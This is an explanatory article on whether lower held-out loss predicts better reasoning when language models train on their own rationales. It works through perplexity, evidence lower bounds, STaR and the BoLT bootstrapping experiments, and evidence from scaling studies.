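# Does better held-out likelihood predict better reasoning when language models train on their own rationales?

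## Likelihood, lower bounds and self-generated rationales

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text. Training raises the probability of the tokens that actually follow. Since the early 2020s, researchers have also trained models on reasoning that the models wrote themselves. A model explains a passage or works towards an answer, and the next version of the model trains on that reasoning along with the original text. Researchers call this added reasoning a chain of thought, a latent thought or a rationale.

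To tell whether training a model on its own rationales is working, researchers commonly measure how well it predicts held-out text, which was kept out of training, or count how many problems it answers correctly. Measuring prediction gives a smoother curve and needs no answer key, but people usually want correct answers. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on its own rationales over several rounds. Its predictions improved smoothly, but its benchmark scores improved unevenly. Researchers who choose training methods by how well the model predicts held-out text are assuming that better prediction means better reasoning.

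### Negative log-likelihood and perplexity

Suppose a held-out text ends with the three tokens "seven apples left". Reading from left to right, a model gives probability 0.5 to "seven", 0.25 to "apples" and 0.125 to "left". The probability of the whole ending is the product, 1/64. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers add logarithms instead, flip the sign and divide by the number of tokens:

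NLL = −(log 0.5 + log 0.25 + log 0.125) / 3 ≈ 1.39 nats per token

This is the negative log-likelihood, or loss, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here e^1.39 = 4, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

If the probabilities are reversed, so that "seven" gets 0.125 and "left" gets 0.5, the probability of the right number drops from one half to one eighth. The NLL and perplexity stay the same because they depend only on the average over tokens, so they can't be used to tell which tokens improved.

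The same drop in loss also reduces perplexity by more points when perplexity is high. A drop of 0.1 nats takes a perplexity of 4 to about 3.6, and a perplexity of 20 to about 18. This makes reductions in perplexity points hard to compare across texts of different difficulty.

### The rationale as a hidden variable

Intermediate text can make a large difference to a model's answers. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out a solution first, and 5.2% when it had to give the answer directly.

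One way to put this into the mathematics is to treat the rationale as a hidden variable z that lies behind a visible text x. The model first writes z with probability p(z), then x with probability p(x | z). The probability of the text is then a sum over every rationale that could have preceded it:

p(x) = Σ_z p(z) p(x | z)

The same formula holds for question answering when everything is conditioned on the question. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) start from this conditional formula in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*.

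In an example with only two possible rationales, the model writes a helpful one with probability 0.2 and an unhelpful one with probability 0.8. The text that follows has probability 0.5 after the helpful rationale and 0.05 after the unhelpful one. The total probability of the text is therefore 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14, and its natural logarithm is −1.97.

Nobody can compute the full sum for real rationales, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^450 different rationales of 100 tokens each, and each term needs its own run of the model. Skipping the rationale and using the probability that the model gives the text directly doesn't help, because, as Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, this non-thinking probability is a different quantity from the sum.

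Random sampling helps only partly. One can estimate log p(x) by drawing rationales from p(z), averaging p(x | z) over them and taking the logarithm. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, do this for reference answers with 1 or 32 sampled rationales, and note that the estimate falls below the true log-probability. The shortfall can be large for a long text, because few rationales sampled without seeing the text will fit it.

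### The evidence lower bound

The usual remedy is to write rationales with the text in view. Call the model that does so the rationale generator, and let q(z | x) be the probability that it writes z when shown x. (It may be the same network as the main model in a different mode.) Multiplying and dividing each term of the sum by q turns the sum into an average over the generator's rationales:

log p(x) = log Σ_z q(z | x) · [p(z, x) / q(z | x)] = log E_q[w(z)], where w(z) = p(z, x) / q(z | x)

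The ratio w is the importance weight, which corrects for having sampled from q. Because the logarithm curves downward, the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Hence

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log w(z)] = ELBO

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. It needs only rationales that the generator can supply and probabilities that the models can evaluate.

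The shortfall has an exact form. Writing p(z, x) as p(z | x) p(x) inside the weight gives

log p(x) = ELBO + posterior gap, where posterior gap = E_q[log q(z | x) − log p(z | x)]

Here p(z | x) is the posterior, the model's distribution over rationales given the text. The gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to the posterior, which is zero only when the two distributions are the same. In the two-rationale case, a generator that picks each rationale half the time gives an ELBO of −2.07, which is 0.10 below the true log-likelihood of −1.97. The ELBO can therefore rise because either the model or the generator has improved, which makes it harder to compare models.

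The same bound also splits another way:

ELBO = E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The average on the left is high when rationales make the text likely. The divergence penalizes rationales that the model would be unlikely to write without seeing the text. The clearest case is a rationale that copies x. It makes x almost certain, but the model was about as unlikely to write the copy unprompted as to write x itself, so the bound barely improves. Perplexity measured only *after* the rationale doesn't include this penalty, so copying lowers it.

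Burda, Grosse and Salakhutdinov (2015), in *Importance Weighted Autoencoders*, tightened the bound by drawing K rationales and averaging their weights before taking the logarithm:

K-sample bound = E[log (1/K)(w(z₁) + … + w(z_K))]

With K = 1 this is the ordinary ELBO. Burda and colleagues proved that adding samples never loosens the bound, and that it converges to log p(x) as K grows, provided the weights are bounded. In the toy case, two samples give −2.02, which halves the gap. Cremer, Morris and Duvenaud (2017) showed in *Reinterpreting Importance-Weighted Autoencoders* that this procedure is equivalent to using the ordinary bound with a more complex generator in place of q, so adding samples improves the generator without further training.

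Zhou and colleagues found that for long rationales, a ratio of probabilities over thousands of tokens varies greatly from sample to sample. When weighting rationales in training, they therefore replace the ratio with its per-token geometric mean, which introduces some bias but is more stable.

### Training on rationales that reach the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known early method, the Self-Taught Reasoner (*STaR*), using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They show the model a few worked examples (ten, for instance) and have it write a rationale and an answer for each question in a training set. They discard every rationale that leads to a wrong answer, fine-tune the original model on the rest, and use the resulting model to write the next batch. Each cycle is called a bootstrap round.

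The loop alone stalls because questions that the model never solves contribute nothing to training. So for each question the model fails, Zelikman and colleagues reveal the correct answer and ask the model for a rationale that leads to it. They then remove the hint from the training example, as if the model had found the reasoning unaided. In the notation above, the hint moves sampling from p(z) towards something like q(z | x).

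On grade-school mathematics, the final STaR model solved 10.7% of test problems. The same base model solved 5.8% after fine-tuning on answers alone and 3.1% when it was only given worked examples. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%, compared with 60.0% for fine-tuning on answers. The method needs a model that can already reason a little. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, failed to improve this way even on arithmetic. The method also works less well when guesses are often correct, because the filter keeps bad rationales that happen to reach the right answer.

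Phan and colleagues interpret STaR as a biased form of expectation-maximization, a standard procedure that alternates between filling in hidden variables and refitting the model to the completed data. It is biased, they argue, because it gives too little weight to hard questions that the model gets wrong even with a hint. Their method keeps one rationale per question in memory and replaces it only when a new one reaches the right answer, so hard questions are less likely to drop out of training.

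When questions have reference answers, likelihood is closely but not perfectly tied to accuracy. Kwiatkowski and colleagues define both measures from the probability that the model reaches the reference answer after writing a rationale. The success rate is the average of that probability over questions, and the log-likelihood is the average of its logarithm. For example, a model that reaches the right answer with probability 0.9 on one question and 0.001 on another has higher expected accuracy than a model with probability 0.4 on both (45% against 40%), but a far worse average log-likelihood (−3.51 against −0.92).

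### Training on ordinary text

Because most text has no answer key, *Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) judges a rationale by whether it makes the following words easier to predict. The model writes several short rationales after every token of a web document, and training reinforces those that raise the probability of the next few real tokens above the average for that position. After training on web text, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on grade-school mathematics and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, with no fine-tuning on either task. The paper acknowledges that rationales would not help a model that already predicted language perfectly.

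Ruan and colleagues also work from ordinary text, but their model writes rationales for passages of several sentences and trains on the combined text by plain next-token prediction. *REER-PT* (Que, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is more selective. It finds sentences with high perplexity, keeps those that a reader could infer from the context, and inserts an explanatory note before each. An annotation model writes and revises the note, which is kept only if it lowers the perplexity of the text that follows. Because this perplexity is computed with the note in context, a note could lower it by copying the text that follows, so the method needs a separate filter to remove notes that give that text away.

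In their results, perplexity fell by between 0.42 and 7.29 points across three comparisons of augmented and original text. A 680-million-parameter model trained on the augmented corpus gained at most 2.07 percentage points on several benchmarks over the same model trained on the original corpus. The perplexity figures are weak evidence by themselves, because the method used perplexity to decide which notes to keep.

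Some of these rationales come from a model other than the one being trained. In *REER-PT* the annotation model may be a different model, and in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) a teacher model inserts thoughts into the pretraining text. If the other model is stronger, part of any gain may come from its knowledge.

### Counting correct answers

Two benchmarks from 2021 recur throughout this research. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced, contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems, 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the task is to find how many each person gets (six). *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 competition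 problems in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, with 5,000 reserved for testing. In one, two consecutive perfect squares differ by 35, and the task is to find the larger (324). A program compares the final answer with the reference after standardizing the format. It does not check the reasoning, so a flawed solution with the right final answer counts as correct.

Scores depend heavily on how a model is tested. In few-shot evaluation, the model sees a handful of solved examples in its prompt and receives no further training. In fine-tuned evaluation, it first trains on the benchmark's own training problems. Hendrycks and colleagues found that a 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 3.0% on MATH few-shot and 5.6% after fine-tuning. Because few-shot scores partly reflect how well a model picks up a task from its prompt, Ruan and colleagues added fine-tuned tests. The drawback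 of fine-tuning is that the score also reflects the extra training.

A further choice is how many attempts to allow. Pass@N is the share of problems for which at least one of N sampled answers is correct. The standard estimator, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), draws n ≥ N answers to a problem, counts the c correct ones and computes

pass@N = 1 − C(n − c, N) / C(n, N)

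where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that N answers picked from the pool are all wrong. With two correct answers out of ten, pass@5 comes to 0.78. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)^5, gives 0.67, and on average it underestimates.

### Four claims about loss and accuracy

"Better likelihood means better reasoning" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

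| Claim | Statement | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Level | Of two models, the one with the lower held-out loss has the higher accuracy. | The model with the worse loss solves more problems. |
| Sign | Any reduction in a model's loss brings some gain in accuracy. | Loss falls while accuracy stands still or drops. |
| Size | Larger reductions in loss bring larger gains in accuracy. | The method with the bigger loss reduction gains fewer points. |
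| Slope | A method whose loss curve is steeper also has a steeper accuracy curve. | Loss curves diverge while accuracy curves stay parallel. |

If the level claim held for every pair of models, including earlier and later versions of the same one, the sign claim would follow. The converse fails because every training run might improve both measures while two differently trained models still rank in opposite orders on them. The size claim also requires a reasonably stable ratio between nats and percentage points. A reduction of 0.1 nats might come with a ten-point gain in one model and no gain in another that is still too weak to finish a solution.

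The slope claim concerns rates of change along an axis, usually the logarithm of data or compute, or the number of bootstrap rounds. It is the boldest of the four because people use slopes to forecast. Ruan and colleagues report a "steeper scaling trend" in likelihood when the rationale generator keeps improving than when they freeze it at an earlier round. This result does not establish whether accuracy will keep pace with likelihood beyond the last measured round.

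Whether likelihood predicts accuracy can also depend on how accuracy is measured. Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 100 passes over the same problems. Its test loss soon began to worsen, yet its accuracy with a single guess kept rising almost throughout, which contradicts the level claim. With 100 guesses per problem, accuracy peaked within the first few passes and then fell sharply. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to the model becoming overconfident and concentrating on too narrow a range of solutions, which does little harm to a single guess but makes most of 100 guesses redundant.

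## What the bootstrapped latent thoughts experiment found

Computing power for training models is growing much faster than the supply of human-written text, so Ruan and colleagues looked for a way to help models learn more from a fixed amount of text. They start from the idea that a web page usually gives the end result of someone's thinking and omits much of the reasoning and background knowledge behind it. People fill in some of these gaps when they read a research paper. The experiment tests whether a language model learns more from a page with the missing reasoning added, and whether the model can learn to write that reasoning itself. The self-training method is called Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts, or BoLT.

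### Adding rationales to web pages

The method cuts each document into passages of about eight sentences. The rationale generator reads each passage along with the three before it, then writes the background knowledge and reasoning steps that could have led an author from the earlier text to the new passage. In one document about principal component analysis, a statistical technique, the author says that the data must first be centred on zero but barely explains why. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote a rationale explaining that without centring, the computed variances would reflect the data's mean as well as its spread.

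A rationale can account for a passage without being true. Another document is a blog post explaining that random currents, not the Earth's rotation, make water swirl around a plughole. A reader's comment asks why, then, the water always turns the same way. GPT-4o-mini's rationale for the comment accepts this mistaken premise and attributes the direction to the Earth's rotation. Training on this rationale could well help a model predict the comment, but it would also teach the model incorrect physics.

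The same network learns both to write rationales and to use them. For each passage x, a coin flip decides whether the rationale z goes before or after it. When the rationale comes first, next-token prediction trains p(z, x), so the model learns to write a rationale and then the passage. When the rationale comes second, it trains q(z | x), so the model learns to explain a passage it has just read. Special markers surround each rationale and indicate the order. In benchmark prompts, the same markers surround the reasoning in the solved examples, so the model writes a rationale for the new question before answering.

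### Training on a stronger model's rationales

Before any bootstrapping, Ruan and colleagues tested whether good rationales help at all, using only rationales written by GPT-4o-mini. They chose to train TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, because it had no specific training in mathematical reasoning. The text was 480 million tokens from FineMath-4+, a collection of web pages rich in mathematical reasoning, and the rationales added about 1.1 billion tokens. Each model trained on 8 billion tokens, counting repeats, which is enough for about five passes over the pages with rationales or 16 over the original pages.

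| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 5.74% | 5.76% |
| 8 billion tokens of original pages, no repetition | 11.18% | 13.27% |
| Paraphrases in four styles | 11.06% | 12.43% |
| Paraphrases with reasoning worked into the text | 19.36% | 21.08% |
| Original pages with rationales | 25.38% | 33.59% |
| Rationales and passages mixed without pairing | 22.38% | 20.17% |

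The model trained with rationales did better than one trained on about 17 times as much original text. Part of this gain presumably comes from GPT-4o-mini's knowledge. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote the paraphrases, which helped less, even when they included detailed reasoning. Pairing each rationale with its own passage also helped, especially on GSM8K.

Ruan and colleagues also tested the model trained with rationales by making it reason in ordinary text, without the special markers. Its score fell from 25.38% to 20.34% on MATH and from 33.59% to 22.97% on GSM8K. Nearly a third of its GSM8K score therefore depended on reasoning in the format it had learned for rationales. Loss on plain pages can't measure that ability directly, because the model writes no rationales there.

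### The bootstrapping algorithm

A model that learns only from GPT-4o-mini's rationales is limited by how good those rationales are. In BoLT the model therefore takes over the writing after a short introduction:

1. **Warm start.** The base model trains on a small set of pages with GPT-4o-mini's rationales, which teaches it the format.
2. **Sampling.** The current model reads each passage of a new or larger corpus and writes K different rationales for it. The default is K = 4.
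3. **Weighting.** The same model computes the importance weight w = p(z, x) / q(z | x) of each rationale, taking the preceding passages into account.
4. **Resampling.** The algorithm picks one of the K rationales at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and discards the others.
5. **Retraining.** A model trains on the passages together with the chosen rationales, then writes the rationales for the next round.

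Steps 2 to 5 make up one bootstrap round. No step uses an answer key.

The weights are meant to improve the model by favouring rationales that make the passage likely and that the model could plausibly have written without seeing the passage. If the model trained on whatever it wrote, there would be no clear reason for it to improve.

In the two-rationale example from the previous section, the generator wrote each rationale half the time, so the helpful one has a weight of 0.10 / 0.5 = 0.20 and the unhelpful one a weight of 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08. With K = 2, if the generator draws one of each, resampling picks the helpful one with probability 0.20 / 0.28, or about 71%. If it draws the same rationale twice, resampling has no effect. Averaged over all possible draws, the helpful rationale ends up in the training data 61% of the time with K = 2 and 66% with K = 4, compared with 50% without resampling.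 As K grows, this share approaches 71%, the posterior probability of the helpful rationale under the model.

Resampling in effect draws from the improved generator described in the previous section, which can be written q̃. The bounds then fall into a fixed order:

log p(x) ≥ ELBO with q̃ ≥ K-sample bound with q ≥ ELBO with q

With K = 2, the four values in the example are −1.97, −1.99, −2.02 and −2.07. The selected rationales provably match the current model's posterior better on average, but they may be incorrect, and the next model may not learn well from them.

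The weights of long rationales vary widely, so resampling can favor one rationale much more strongly than in the example. If the log weights of two rationales differ by 5 nats, one is about 150 times as likely to be picked as the other, and resampling almost always picks the one with the highest weight.

### Four rounds on the same pages

In the first of two bootstrapping set-ups, Ruan and colleagues kept the corpus fixed at 1.92 billion tokens of FineMath-4+. The warm start used a separate 240 million tokens, for which GPT-4o-mini wrote about 550 million tokens of rationales. In every round, they started again from the original TinyLlama and trained it for two passes over the augmented corpus, about 13 billion tokens in total. Models from different rounds therefore trained on the same pages equally often, and only the rationales differed.

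Two baselines trained on the pages without rationales. One made two passes over the corpus, as the bootstrapped models did. The other trained on as many tokens as the bootstrapped models, which meant about 3.4 times as many passes. The second comparison still somewhat favours the bootstrapped models, because it leaves out the compute used to write rationales. Each round requires generating roughly 18 billion tokens, with four rationales written per passage and one kept. The bootstrapped models also learned indirectly from GPT-4o-mini, through the warm start. Comparisons between rounds are cleaner, since every round shares the warm start and uses about the same amount of compute.

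Ruan and colleagues measured the K-sample bound per token on 1,000 held-out documents from FineMath-4+, with four rationales for each passage. They also measured the negative log-likelihood of the same documents without rationales. Both measures have drawbacks. The bound may lie well below the true log-likelihood, and the plain documents lack the rationales that accompanied all the text in the models' bootstrap training. Ruan and colleagues present the bound mainly as a check that training improves the quantity it optimizes.

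The researchers measured accuracy on MATH and GSM8K, both few-shot and after fine-tuning. The few-shot tests used two prompts, one with reasoning by GPT-4o-mini and a standard one. For MATH, the standard prompt was the Minerva prompt, which contains four solved problems from an earlier paper. Fine-tuning took five passes over the training problems, with synthetic reasoning added. A third benchmark, the science and mathematics part of the multiple-choice test MMLU, was not useful here because scores stayed below 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

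| Measure | Change over four rounds on the fixed corpus |
|---|---|
| K-sample bound, held-out FineMath | Improves through round four |
| NLL, held-out FineMath | Improves through round four |
| MATH, few-shot | Improves through round three, then levels off |
| MATH, fine-tuned | Improves through round four |
| GSM8K, fine-tuned | Clear gain in round two, then levels off |
| GSM8K, few-shot | Falls over the rounds, but stays above both raw-data baselines |
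| NLL, general web text | Worse than for the warm-start model |

Likelihood and accuracy agree best on MATH. The few-shot gains appeared with both prompts, and the bootstrapped models beat both raw-data baselines, by a larger margin with the Minerva prompt. Ruan and colleagues suspect that the gains levelled off after round three partly because few-shot scoring is coarse, and the continued gains after fine-tuning fit that explanation. In their smaller preliminary experiments, few-shot scores stopped improving after round two, so they speculate that larger models could keep improving for longer.

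These accuracy differences are small enough that noise is a concern. Ruan and colleagues averaged five training runs for each bootstrap round and three for each baseline. For the fine-tuned scores, they combined three training runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The notes to their code (Ecosyste.ms, *Reasoning to Learn by Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts*, 2025) recommend at least three runs, because benchmark scores vary so much from run to run, and recommend the fine-tuned tests as the smoother measure.

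The main plots show the best result each run reached at any point during training. Picking the best of several noisy measurements inflates the result, especially for accuracy, the noisiest measure here. The full training curves give a similar ranking with more scatter. The general upward trend on MATH is therefore fairly credible, but a small difference between two neighbouring rounds is weak evidence.

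### Why the GSM8K results matter

On GSM8K, the link between likelihood and accuracy is much weaker. Even after fine-tuning, accuracy did not clearly improve in rounds three and four, although likelihood did. Ruan and colleagues suggest this may be because more training on heavily mathematical pages does little for simple word problems.

The few-shot scores fell. Ruan and colleagues show several problems that earlier models solved but the round-four model got wrong. In one, 54 students are to form six equal groups, but the activity requires 12 groups, so the correct answer is six more groups. The round-four model mistook 12 for the number of students in each group, divided 54 by 12, and eventually answered two. In another, Mandy owes Benedict $100 at 2% interest a month. The model correctly calculated three months' interest as $6 but gave that as the amount to repay, leaving out the original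 $100.

In these examples the arithmetic is easy, but the model misreads the question. A few chosen examples can't establish a cause, and Ruan and colleagues call them preliminary. They tentatively suggest that training on mathematical pages weakened the model's general understanding of language. They found some support for this in held-out text from DCLM, a general web corpus. The bootstrapped models predicted this text worse than the warm-start model, and the raw-data baseline with more passes over FineMath predicted it worse than the one with fewer. Ruan and colleagues also suggest that training on its own output may amplify a model's biases.

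The decline disappeared after fine-tuning, so the later models had not permanently lost the ability to solve grade-school problems. But without fine-tuning, and with a few examples in the prompt, models with better held-out likelihood gave worse answers to these problems.

### What happened to the rationales

The rationales also improved in an example that Ruan and colleagues print, which shows three versions for the same passage. The passage, from a homework forum, asks for the price of a dryer when a washer and dryer cost $659 together and the washer costs $91 less than the dryer. The round-one rationale treats the washer as the more expensive machine, subtracts incorrectly and arrives at $380. The round-two version subtracts correctly but gives the washer's price, $284, as the dryer's. By round four, the rationale reaches the right answer, $375.

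The passage includes the first lines of a solution but stops before the answer. The importance weights could therefore favor a rationale that reached $375 only to the extent that sound reasoning also made the visible lines more likely. Better prediction can lead to better reasoning only if the method produces improvements like this one. Ruan and colleagues selected this example to illustrate a correction, so it shows that such improvements happen but not how often.

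Errors also remained in the model's rationales for other pages. One page has a question about the percentage decrease when someone cuts four feet from a 12-foot board. In the rationale before the question, the model confuses the length removed with the length left and gives 66%, when the correct answer is about 33%. In its rationale for the next passage, it gives the correct answer.

### Drawing more rationales per passage

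To test whether choosing among several rationales helps, Ruan and colleagues repeated the first round with K = 1, 2, 4 and 8 sampled rationales. They kept all other settings the same and trained three models for each value. Both the K-sample bound and MATH accuracy improved with every increase in K. The gains also appeared on GSM8K and with different prompts.

With K = 1, the model trains on whatever rationale it generates, without selection. Comparing this with larger values of K therefore isolates the effect of selection by weight, and gives the experiment's most direct evidence that choosing rationales for likelihood can improve reasoning. Doubling K doubles the number of rationales to generate and score, so Ruan and colleagues chose K = 4 as a compromise between performance and computing time.

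Within round one, more samples improved both held-out likelihood and GSM8K accuracy. From one round to the next, likelihood again improved, but few-shot GSM8K accuracy fell. A lower loss on held-out mathematical pages was therefore not enough to predict even whether GSM8K accuracy would rise or fall. One would also have needed to know whether the improvement came from more samples or from further rounds.

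### New pages in every round

Restarting from TinyLlama each round allows a clean comparison but wastes most of the earlier training. In the second set-up, Ruan and colleagues kept training the same model and gave it new pages in every round. After a warm start on 240 million tokens, the four rounds used 0.96, 0.96, 1.92 and 3.84 billion tokens of original text. The cumulative total doubled with each round after the first, from 0.96 to 7.68 billion. The results look like an ordinary data-scaling curve when plotted against the logarithm of this total.

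In the main runs, the model kept improving, and its latest version wrote the rationales for each new batch of pages. In the comparison runs, a frozen earlier model wrote the rationales for all later batches, while the model in training continued to learn. Both kinds of run used the same original pages, so a difference between them should come from the quality of the rationales.

The runs with an improving generator had a steeper likelihood trend, both on the K-sample bound and on the NLL of plain pages. They also scored higher on MATH, and their lead grew in the later rounds. With the Minerva prompt they still led, but their lead in round four was smaller.

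This is the experiment's best evidence for the slope claim, because a steeper likelihood curve accompanied a widening accuracy gap. But the curves cover only four rounds, and they all begin at the same point because the warm-start model wrote the round-one rationales in every run. Freezing the generator after the warm start can therefore affect only rounds two to four, and freezing it after round two can affect only round four. Each curve averages three training runs. Ruan and colleagues did not fit an exponent to any of them, so "steeper" describes only the plotted points, and there is no rate to extrapolate safely to a fifth round.

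Accuracy for this set-up is also reported only on MATH. On the fixed corpus, MATH accuracy followed likelihood most closely, while few-shot GSM8K accuracy moved in the opposite direction. A GSM8K curve for the second set-up would have been a harder test of whether the steeper likelihood trend meant better reasoning in general.

### Did rationales lower the loss compared with raw text?

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) describe the likelihood results quite differently in a later paper, *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*. They write that the earlier work "failed to observe a loss improvement from latent thoughts on math web data". A simple misunderstanding seems unlikely, because Tatsunori Hashimoto co-wrote both papers and Kim, Kotha and colleagues thank Yangjun Ruan for discussions and feedback.

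Taken literally, the statement conflicts with the published results, in which the bound and the NLL both improved through round four. The two papers probably refer to different comparisons. Ruan and colleagues compare FineMath likelihoods across successive bootstrap rounds. They use MATH, GSM8K and the NLL of general web text to compare bootstrapped models with models trained on raw pages. They never state that rationales gave a lower FineMath loss than training on the raw pages. Kim and colleagues don't name their baseline, but raw-data training is the obvious candidate, since their own paper measures loss against it. Later in the paper, they cite Ruan and colleagues' experiment as evidence that a model can learn from rationales it writes itself.

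If this reading is right, the bootstrapped models solved more MATH problems than the raw-data models without achieving a lower loss on held-out mathematical text. That would be a serious problem for the level claim. A researcher choosing between the two training methods by held-out loss alone would have had no reason to add rationales, and would have missed a clear gain in accuracy.

Neither measure compares the bootstrapped models fairly with models trained on raw data, so the bootstrapped models may be better at predicting text than these results suggest. The NLL on plain pages puts them at a disadvantage because their training text had rationales between the passages and the test pages don't. As Ruan and colleagues point out, this measure also doesn't use the model's ability to write a rationale first. The K-sample bound does use rationales, but even if a model's bound is worse than a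 raw-data model's exact log-likelihood, its true log-likelihood could still be better.

Results from Kim and colleagues make this more plausible. They trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens of general web text and had a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, write rationales at up to 32 points in each document. They used the earlier paper's approach and nearly all of its prompt, but also mixed in the unaltered documents. The loss on plain held-out web text fell from 3.55 with the original documents alone to about 3.34, and average accuracy on three benchmarks of everyday reasoning and science questions rose by 9%.

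So rationales can lower the loss on plain text. Mixing in original documents may be an important part of the reason, since it trains the model on text in the same form as the test. In a related experiment with paraphrases in place of rationales, Kim and colleagues attribute about 70% of the loss improvement to this mixing. But their study also used a different corpus, a much stronger rationale generator and a different way of dividing up documents, so it can't establish why the loss wasn't lower in the BoLT experiment. A direct test would repeat the BoLT training with some plain pages mixed in and compare its FineMath loss with that of the raw-data baselines.

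### How the four claims fare

All the bootstrapping results come from one model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on a few billion tokens of mostly mathematical text. Ruan and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and attribute its small scale to their computing budget. The experiment can provide counterexamples to a general claim that better held-out likelihood predicts better reasoning, but its positive results may not carry over to larger models or other kinds of text.

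The claim about size is the hardest to judge because the bootstrapping results appear as plots, with no table of values and no estimate of how many percentage points of accuracy go with each nat of loss. In the test with different values of K, larger likelihood gains did accompany larger accuracy gains. But in the fourth bootstrapping round, likelihood still improved clearly while few-shot MATH accuracy hardly changed.

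| Claim | Results in its favour | Results against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level: lower loss means higher accuracy | Later rounds generally have better likelihood and higher MATH scores. | Few-shot GSM8K is lower in later rounds. Bootstrapped models may also beat raw-data models on MATH without a better loss. | Mostly holds for MATH between rounds, fails as a general rule |
| Sign: any reduction in loss brings some gain | Fine-tuned MATH improves through round four. More samples per passage help on both benchmarks. | Few-shot MATH and fine-tuned GSM8K level off while likelihood still improves. Few-shot GSM8K falls. | Fails as a general rule |
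| Size: larger reductions bring larger gains | Raising K from 1 to 8 steadily improves likelihood and accuracy. | Round four improves likelihood clearly but few-shot MATH very little. | Not properly tested |
| Slope: a steeper loss curve means a steeper accuracy curve | With new pages in every round, an improving generator gives a steeper likelihood trend and a growing lead on MATH. | The lead in round four is less marked with the Minerva prompt. | Some support on MATH, from four rounds and no fitted slope |

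## The case that held-out likelihood is a sound guide

The BoLT results count against any general rule that better likelihood brings better reasoning. Many researchers still choose training methods by held-out loss, with good reason. The careful ones expect that, among models trained on similar text, the one with the lower held-out loss will answer more questions correctly, provided the accuracy test is good. When loss and accuracy disagree, they first suspect a problem with the accuracy score.

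Measuring loss takes little compute, because a model can score a document in one pass without generating text. Loss is also smooth, because every token contributes to it. Kim and colleagues measure it on 1,000 held-out web documents, or over a million predictions at their corpus's average length of 1,243 tokens. The GSM8K test set yields about a thousand results, each either right or wrong.

Loss is also hard to game, at least on fixed text that the model has never seen. Suppose one word comes next 70% of the time and another comes next the other 30%. A model that gives the first word a probability of 0.7 has an expected loss of 0.61 nats. If it gives that word 0.99, its expected loss more than doubles, to 1.39. Both models would pick the same word and be right 70% of the time, so an accuracy test wouldn't distinguish them. This also means that loss can fall a long way without any answer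 changing.

### From loss to average error

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, looked for a formula connecting the two measures. They trained 104 models, with between 11 million and 6.9 billion parameters, on three large text collections. They then compared each model's loss on held-out web text with its average error rate on 17 tasks. Among models trained on the same collection, the results fitted a simple curve:

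average error = ε − k · exp(−γ · loss)

The constants ε, k and γ are fitted to the data. Error falls whenever loss falls, which is the sign claim. The curve also gets steeper as loss falls, so each further reduction of 0.1 nats removes more errors than the one before. Larger reductions therefore bring larger gains, but the number of percentage points gained per nat depends on the model's starting loss.

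To test the curve, Gadre and colleagues fitted it to smaller models and predicted the average error of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, which took 20 times as much compute to train. For the three text collections, the predictions missed by 0.05%, 0.14% and 2.94% of the measured error. When they left a single 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit, the 0.05% miss grew to 10.64%.

Predictions for single tasks were much less accurate. They were off by 26% to 82% on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene is most likely to continue, and by 5% to 29% on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. The average was presumably easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancel. This matters for reasoning, because someone who wants a model to be better at mathematics needs a prediction for that particular skill.

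Gadre and colleagues also chose their 17 tasks from a set of 46, keeping those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored ten points above chance. Neither GSM8K nor MATH was among them. The study is good evidence that loss tracks average performance on a broad set of easier tasks when the training data stays the same.

### Models of different sizes with the same loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested each model on 12 benchmarks, including GSM8K. When they plotted scores on each benchmark separately against training loss, the points from all three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained for a long time and a large model trained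 briefly scored about the same if their losses matched.

The pattern also held for 28 smaller models trained separately, and for most of the published results from Meta's LLaMA models. For GSM8K, the rank correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.975, where −1 would mean that every reduction in loss came with higher accuracy. This strongly supports the level claim on a reasoning benchmark. The correlation was weaker for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, at −0.804.

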